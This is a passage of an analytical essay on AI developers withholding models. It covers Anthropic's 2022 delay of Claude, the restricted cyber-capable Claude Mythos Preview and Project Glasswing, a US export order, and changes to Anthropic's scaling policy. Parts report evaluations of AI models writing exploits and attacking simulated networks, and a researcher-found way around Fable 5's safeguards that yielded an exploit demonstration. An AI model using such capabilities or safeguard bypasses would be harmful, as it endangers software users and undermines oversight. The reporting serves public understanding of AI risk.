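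Google's refusal to release Meena may also have made the risk worse by moving it outside the company. Google had lawyers, a large safety staff and a reputation to protect, and Shazeer and De Freitas might have stayed if it had released Meena in some limited form. The same doubt applies to the case of Google's face recognition and Clearview, but it is a little stronger here because Google's own engineers built the riskier product after leaving over its refusal to release the original.

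### The Claude of 2022

Anthropic waited for a different reason. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, according to its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to that summer, when the company had just finished training Claude and Dario Amodei had to choose between launching it and doing more safety testing. These dates are compatible, since a model needs further training and testing before it can hold a useful conversation.

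Anthropic's roughly 50 employees discussed on Slack whether to release Claude. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic*, an article in the Indian magazine Open, that some of them worried more about Claude succeeding than failing, because once people saw what it could do, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei shared this fear and kept Claude private.

He gave the same account on an Indian podcast in February 2026, according to NDTV. He said that only Anthropic and "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models had become, and that he worried a release would "kick off an arms race" before anyone had time to build them safely.

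Roose (2023), in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, gives another explanation. After several weeks inside the company, he wrote that employees had feared how people might misuse the model. Anthropic's 2023 essay mentions only that the company preferred to use Claude for safety research and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. Accounts that a company gives years later, when the decision has become part of its reputation, deserve some suspicion.

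But the essay also contains the best evidence that the worry about a race was real at the time. Anthropic wrote that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public chatbots had narrowed. That gap matters a great deal if the aim is to avoid showing competitors something new, but if misuse had been the main concern, it would have mattered less than how well the safeguards worked.

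Anthropic's motive is unusual among the cases so far. It worried mainly about what other laboratories would do once they had seen Claude, so releasing even a harmless Claude could be dangerous. Berg worried about what his own bacteria might do, and OpenAI about what people might do with GPT-2.

In 2022, Anthropic also seemed to be giving up much less by holding back its chatbot than it does in hindsight. Even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation. Its staff had orders not to call it a product launch, and referred to it internally as a "low-key research preview", according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, which summarizes an article from ChatGPT's third anniversary. Anthropic had raised $580 million that April in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it did not urgently need customers. Amodei knew he was giving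 up a chance at fame and money, but he couldn't have known that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history up to that point.

### From the decision to the launch

According to Perrigo, ChatGPT came out about three months after Amodei's decision. Once it was out, keeping Claude secret could do little to prevent a race, and Anthropic prepared to release it. Partners including the workspace company Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo tested Claude for some months. Anthropic formally introduced it on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. That July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and opened a free chatbot website to the public in the United States and Britain.

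Claude was unavailable to the public for about seven months after the decision, and ordinary people could not easily use it for another four. Anthropic held it back for the first three months to avoid a race. The company, which was much smaller than OpenAI, spent the rest of the time building and testing a product. Caution also contributed to this later delay. Roose found that Claude 2 took months to come out partly because the staff who tested it for dangers kept finding new ones.

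Critics thought Anthropic should have kept waiting. When the company posted *Core Views on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked why it had released Claude when doing so could only make the race worse, and suggested that it say so if it needed the money. Another noted that the first limited release had come about two months after FTX went bankrupt. The money FTX had already invested was safe, but Anthropic could expect no more from FTX, and each generation of models cost far more to train than the last. The need for revenue probably influenced the release date, along with the smaller gap that Anthropic mentioned.

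Anthropic used the extra time for research. In December 2022 it published a method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and use a second model to judge and correct the first model's answers against it, so people need to rate fewer answers by hand. Anthropic has trained Claude with this method since the first public version. It might have done the same research with a chatbot already on the market, though perhaps with fewer people, because running a popular service would have occupied much of its staff of 50.

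### Did word of Claude hasten ChatGPT?

Amodei said on the podcast that "probably the world gained a few months". One objection is that OpenAI found out about Claude anyway and hurried because of it, so the race began earlier than it would have without Anthropic.

The most detailed evidence is a Reuters report from June 2026, which Inside Retail republished. Four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the reaction as "we got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out at the end of the month. The article that Briefly summarizes also reports that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market, but adds that he wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology.

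There is fairly good evidence that rumours of Claude affected ChatGPT's release date. Several people describe it, the timing fits, and The Atlantic published a similar account in November 2023, long before both companies were preparing to sell shares. The evidence that ChatGPT would otherwise have waited until March is weaker. All the sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years earlier, and managers considered the March date "at one point", which does not make it a firm plan. A separate team at OpenAI was already working on a chat interface, so some version might have come out that winter anyway.

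Amodei and his critics can both be right, because they are comparing what happened with different alternatives.

| Course of events | Public race begins |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it is ready | About August or September 2022 |
| Anthropic withholds Claude, but OpenAI hears of it (what happened) | November 30, 2022 |
| OpenAI hears nothing and keeps to the date it had considered | March 2023 |

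Withholding Claude gained about three months compared with releasing it at once, which matches Amodei's estimate. If OpenAI had never heard of it, the gain would have been up to three and a half months longer. But a public launch would have alarmed OpenAI even more than the rumours did, so the objection is a weaker argument against withholding Claude than against building such a model or for guarding the secret more carefully.

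This kind of leak works differently from most of the earlier ones. Physicists learned something new about nature from the fission papers. OpenAI already knew how to build a chatbot and had most of one, so it learned from the rumours only that somebody else might be first.

Few people could use the three months well, because hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew that such chatbots existed. The clearest use of the time was Anthropic's own safety research. Perrigo observes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to the dangers Amodei had been worrying about. Amodei testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and he would have had a much smaller audience a year earlier. By delaying the race, Anthropic probably also delayed the public debate about it by about as long.

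### What waiting cost Anthropic

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Perrigo judges that withholding Claude "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars". Amodei said in 2026 that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost his company the lead in consumer AI. Reuters found that Anthropic needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI.

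Nobody has published a calculation behind the billions Anthropic is said to have lost, and it would not have earned all that ChatGPT did. OpenAI had several times as many staff, and Microsoft supplied it with computing power. If 100 million people had come to Claude in the autumn of 2022, Anthropic could not have served them. It could have used the attention to raise money and buy more computers, but a better-equipped rival might still have overtaken it within months. The loss was large, but what Anthropic lost was a chance at the consumer market, and nobody can say how good that chance was.

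In return, Anthropic gained a reputation for caring about safety, the value of which is even harder to measure. Many people who worried about the dangers of AI took the decision as a sign that the company would put safety above money. In October 2023 Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that contrasted Anthropic's restraint favourably with the launch of ChatGPT. The paper greatly annoyed Altman. Roose thought that Anthropic's concern with safety had improved its image and given its executives more influence with lawmakers. The White House invited Amodei to a meeting on AI in May 2023, when his company had fewer than 200 employees. A reputation like this also helps to recruit researchers who share the concern.

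Whatever Anthropic lost by withholding its chatbot, the loss did not last. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, although growth had slowed and the company was making an operating loss again (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the end of May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*), more than OpenAI for the first time.

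Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the part it passes on to Amazon and Google for selling its models, whereas OpenAI counts only what is left after it has paid Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that this makes Anthropic look billions of dollars bigger than it is. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but most of this was an accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had to revalue notes it had sold to investors because its own shares had become more valuable. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

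On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. It was the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of that day, as calculated in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

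Anthropic overtook OpenAI by concentrating on business customers. The change came in late 2025, after a major update to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude, and OpenAI earned much of its money from them. Singh suggests that Anthropic's late start pushed it toward businesses. The public already had a reason to go to ChatGPT, so Anthropic put Claude into programs that people were using at work. If so, the restraint of 2022 may have helped Anthropic by accident. It would be rash to count on that, because most companies that lose an early lead do not find a larger market to enter instead.

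Singh also writes that the founders have told investors they are prepared to make the same decision again. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as more reserved, because it treats slowing AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together.

### How the two delays compare

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Protecting trust in its search engine | Avoiding a race between laboratories |
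| Time between having a chatbot and ChatGPT's launch | Almost three years | About three months after the decision |
| Time between ChatGPT's launch and its own | Under four months | Three and a half months |
| Main cost | Two leading researchers, and a late start in chatbots | A chance to lead the consumer market |
| Recovery | By late 2025, in the same market | By 2026, mainly among businesses |

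Google had withheld its chatbot for three years when ChatGPT appeared, roughly ten times as long as Anthropic, but its losses were not proportionally larger. For most of that time the delay did Google almost no harm, apart from the departure of Shazeer and De Freitas, because there was no popular chatbot to take its customers. Most of both companies' losses came in the few months after November 2022, when millions of people chose their first chatbot and only ChatGPT was easy to get.

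Google and Anthropic held back for very different reasons, but neither was a good reason to wait once a competitor had launched. Google held back because a launch could damage its reputation, but once ChatGPT was popular, having no chatbot damaged it more. Anthropic held back to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI then started one. A company that thought the chatbot itself would hurt people would have had more reason to keep waiting. Google's worries about accuracy were of this kind, and they still applied to Bard on the day it came out.

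The recoveries of Google and Anthropic are weaker evidence than they seem about how much restraint hurts a company. Google had enormous profits to draw on, and Anthropic found a product that businesses wanted badly. Comparing Anthropic, now worth $1.75 trillion, with Character.AI, which released its chatbot first and is now bankrupt, shows little about whether waiting helps, because the two start-ups sold such different things. A small company that had waited like Anthropic and then failed to raise money in 2023 would probably have disappeared, and few people would now remember that it had held anything back.

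## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given only to defenders, 2026

Four years after it kept its first chatbot private, Anthropic again decided not to release a model to the public. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. This time it gave about 50 outside organizations access so that they could repair their programs before attackers had anything similar.

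### Why the same skill helps both sides

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner didn't intend, such as crash or reveal private files. An exploit is a working method for using that mistake. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills, and an attacker needs both.

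Defenders mainly need the ability to find flaws. Once a program's developers know about a flaw, they can write a patch, a correction that users install. But exploits help defenders too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is. Removing a model's ability to write exploits would therefore also make it less useful for defence.

The outcome depends on who finds a software flaw first and how quickly everyone installs the patch. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. A model that finds flaws easily makes that schedule harder to keep. Even a short period of restricted access could be valuable, because flaws repaired during it usually stay repaired after attackers get their own model. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, nobody had comparable repairs to make during the delay.

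### What the tests measured

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises in which a program must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of these exercises before April 2025.

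The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No one defended the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

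Anthropic reported more dramatic results from its own tests, in which it gave both models known flaws in the Firefox browser to exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, according to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the flaw.

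In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months, but even 3 months is a real jump.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the organizations were also spending far more on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. The security start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring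 data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier AI tools had missed. Epoch AI thought the model's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

If this is right, the new model's main advance was in the skill that attackers need more than defenders do. That strengthens the case for keeping it from the public, but it weakens the claim that defenders needed this model in particular. Defenders could already do a lot with publicly available models. For example, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

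### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. They could use it on their own code and on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

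Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It wanted to sell models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

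On June 2 Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable way to choose when places are few. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools, so the enlarged group was a tiny part of those it thought needed them.

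### Fable 5 and the government's order

In the June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic had accepted less precise safeguards in order to make them strong. Smaller AI systems called classifiers watched each conversation and blocked anything that looked like dangerous security work. They blocked more broadly than in any earlier release, which meant stopping many requests that were probably harmless. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already available, may also have hurried the company.

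Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an export order from the Commerce Department and switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that one narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that no leading company could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone.

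The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws and that all eight models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the results make the order look disproportionate if the Amazon report was the government's only evidence.

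Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. On June 26 the government approved returning Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on July 1.

Anthropic's account describes a constructive resolution. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports more bluntly that the department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week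 government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

By late June, Anthropic no longer had full control of the restriction. In April it had chosen who could use its strongest model, but now it was waiting for officials to approve the list. The influenza pause of 2012 also began voluntarily and ended with some researchers waiting for the government's permission.

In October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access.

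### How many flaws people fixed

Anthropic published its first results on May 22 in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

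These figures mostly cover companies working on their own code, which have paid engineers and don't need to be persuaded that a report is genuine. Anthropic's separate search of open-source software went much more slowly. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. The company pointed out that it was still early in the 90-day period and that its count probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

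By November the backlog was much larger. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 without it, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything. So the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on after review. Some of those were duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported others directly, but it acknowledged that it had confirmed many flaws it hadn't yet had the capacity to report, so those findings weren't yet protecting anyone.

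The company's public ledger, which tracks individual findings, shows a lower fix rate. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 193 had yet to be reported. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn 419. By these counts, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the valid flaws they knew about, compared with about 12 percent by the dashboard's.

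Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 patches on the dashboard. In about two months, then, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard gained 208 patches.

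Neither count includes what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found and quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck's review is therefore good evidence about the open-source part of the project, but not about all of Glasswing. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

The quality of the reports is a separate problem. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess. The 94.2 percent on Anthropic's dashboard may not conflict with these results, because it covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed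 and counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer sees no need to fix.

In October Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck, with about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws reviewed. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. This moves some of the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time, but only to those who request scans.

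### How soon OpenAI caught up

On April 30, 23 days after the Mythos announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the 32-step attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview scored 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute had reported a score of 73 percent for Mythos Preview earlier in the month, so the gap between the two models means little.

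Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were less equal than they looked. Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, not the stronger one that partners received in April. Others were too easy for both models to show a difference between them. When the institute tested the April version, the model completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview seven.

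So the time to imitation depends on the skill. It was about three weeks at most for breaking into a weakly defended network and longer for the hardest exploits, perhaps about four months if the gap between the two models on Epoch AI's trend is a fair guide.

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available instead of limiting it to defenders, and sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is limited because only a few weeks had passed and GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits than the model Anthropic had withheld.

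OpenAI probably did not need the Mythos announcement to develop similar skills. The institute thought that such skills were emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, The Decoder reported. Holding back a model can't delay rivals who are developing the same skills independently, and can only give defenders a chance to act first.

Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April 7, so they had perhaps two months before GPT-5.5 was a partial substitute. Mozilla could find vulnerabilities, fix them and ship the patches in about that time. Such companies had a real head start under the condition Commey proposed, that protection must be ready before attackers have a substitute. Most open-source maintainers did not, because they were still waiting for reports or working through them when GPT-5.5 appeared.

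The evidence on Google and on open-weight models is thinner. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on a test of complete attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 29 percent, but Google had released its model months earlier. In the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K2, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Those flaws were simple, so this doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could match Mythos Preview on hard ones.

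On June 2 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one sooner, at least on the easier measures. It is too early to judge the forecast for the industry as a whole, because the predicted period began only in December 2026 and runs to June 2027. The forecast is also hard to score because Anthropic did not specify how many companies it meant or which tests would count.

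### What it cost Anthropic, and what it gained

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model, from the April announcement to the launch of Fable 5. Customers could still buy its Opus models in the meantime, and even with any lost sales, the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. The $100 million in free use, valued at list price, equals about 0.6 percent of that revenue, and the computing would have cost Anthropic less.

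Once partners had used up their credits, they paid for the restricted model at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, costs $8 and $40. Anthropic therefore gave up much less by restricting access than it did by keeping Claude private in 2022, when nobody outside the company could pay to use it.

In return, Anthropic got its model used at some of the world's largest technology companies, which were likely customers. It also launched a security product for businesses and worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate methods of bypassing safeguards. It advised the government on an executive order about AI and security, signed on June 2. This kind of influence is valuable, but it did not protect the company from the export order ten days later. Officials may even have acted faster because they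 had spent two months hearing warnings about how dangerous a model like Mythos could be.

### Was it marketing?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a "fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. He objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a similar complaint that outsiders could not evaluate the model.

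In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), researcher Patrick Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. In August he had told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply but the number attackers exploited was not growing.

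Low exploitation can't show that the flaws were harmless, because defenders may have found them first. It also can't show that Glasswing prevented attacks, because attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws in any year.

Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified. He relied partly on accounts from people with no stake in Anthropic's publicity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had said that AI-written security reports had changed within a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Stenberg had said he was spending hours a day on such reports. These accounts support Willison's claim that the danger was real, but they concern AI models in general and describe a change that began before the Mythos announcement.

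Others took positions in between. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gave a 50% chance that people had exaggerated the model's abilities. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model was on trend given its larger size, but that it had crossed a threshold where these skills were frightening enough to make Glasswing necessary. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities were not just hype and that releasing them widely would force everyone to patch much faster.

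Schneier's doubts about finding flaws were well founded, because the evidence for a leap there is weak. The critics were mostly wrong about exploits, and the AI Security Institute's tests answer the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims. Anthropic has only partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For each flaw in its ledger, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered them. A match shows that Anthropic had recorded those details by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

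A shortage of computing power is another possible motive. A model that expensive to use is probably expensive to run, and Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to all its customers in April. There is some evidence of a shortage that summer. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wrote that Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 out of ordinary subscriptions because of worries about capacity. Anthropic abandoned the plan in July under competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But that was a different model, and a company short of computing power could have raised prices or set usage limits without inviting 50 organizations to use $100 million worth for free. Scarcity may have made the restriction easier to accept in April, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose companies that maintain critical software, or why it put so much work into blocking security requests before it sold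 Fable 5 to everyone else.

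## Promises to pause and the training delays of 2026

Six weeks before it restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. It had made the promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though it had withdrawn the promise nine months earlier.

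Szilard, Berg and Google's managers decided to hold back something they already had or could foresee, whereas Anthropic made its promise before it knew how dangerous its models would become or how much it would lose by stopping.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first RSP described rising levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to pause its development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, quotes the company's later description of this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and AI laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

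The promise always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

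This exception was in a footnote, and many people went on treating the promise as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. There is no public record of the company pausing anything under the promise before dropping it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all AI developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead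 would not have helped anyone.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once a developer's models can automate the work of top research teams, the developer protect their weights even against theft by powerful states. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It would publish the results but does not promise to reach the recommended level of protection on its own.

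Anthropic has partly replaced its promise to pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that add significant risks. In them, Anthropic has to admit when it thinks a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it uses that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

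An appendix keeps a much weaker version of the promise, which depends on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
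| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety case | To match their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means, for now, able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

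The policies of 2024 and 2026 both made allowances for competitors, but they start from opposite defaults. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival had none. Under the 2026 policy, it begins with looser safeguards and tightens them if it is well ahead or its rivals are careful. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals have, because the old policy then required it to stop and the new one lets it continue. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

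The promise in the first row is also strongest when keeping it would hurt Anthropic least. A company with a clear lead can wait with less risk of falling behind, and Anthropic may stop waiting once its lead is gone. It treated its first chatbot in much the same way, keeping Claude private in 2022 and releasing it after the gap with public chatbots narrowed.

### The argument over dropping the promise

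Williams and Freund were at first mostly critical. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, in a way that a written report cannot. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

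The main defence is that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained this reasoning in a post. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

Williams and Freund came to take a more favourable view. If Anthropic was not going to pause, they preferred that it say so rather than leave in place a promise it would use a footnote to avoid. They were less alarmed than some other critics partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

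The point about incentives is good, and it would apply to any company that both measures the danger and bears the consequence of what it finds. But it is a better argument for having someone else do the measuring than for dropping the consequence. The defence based on honesty also supports much of the critics' case, because it implies that for more than two years Anthropic got credit for a promise it probably would not have kept.

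### OpenAI stops twice

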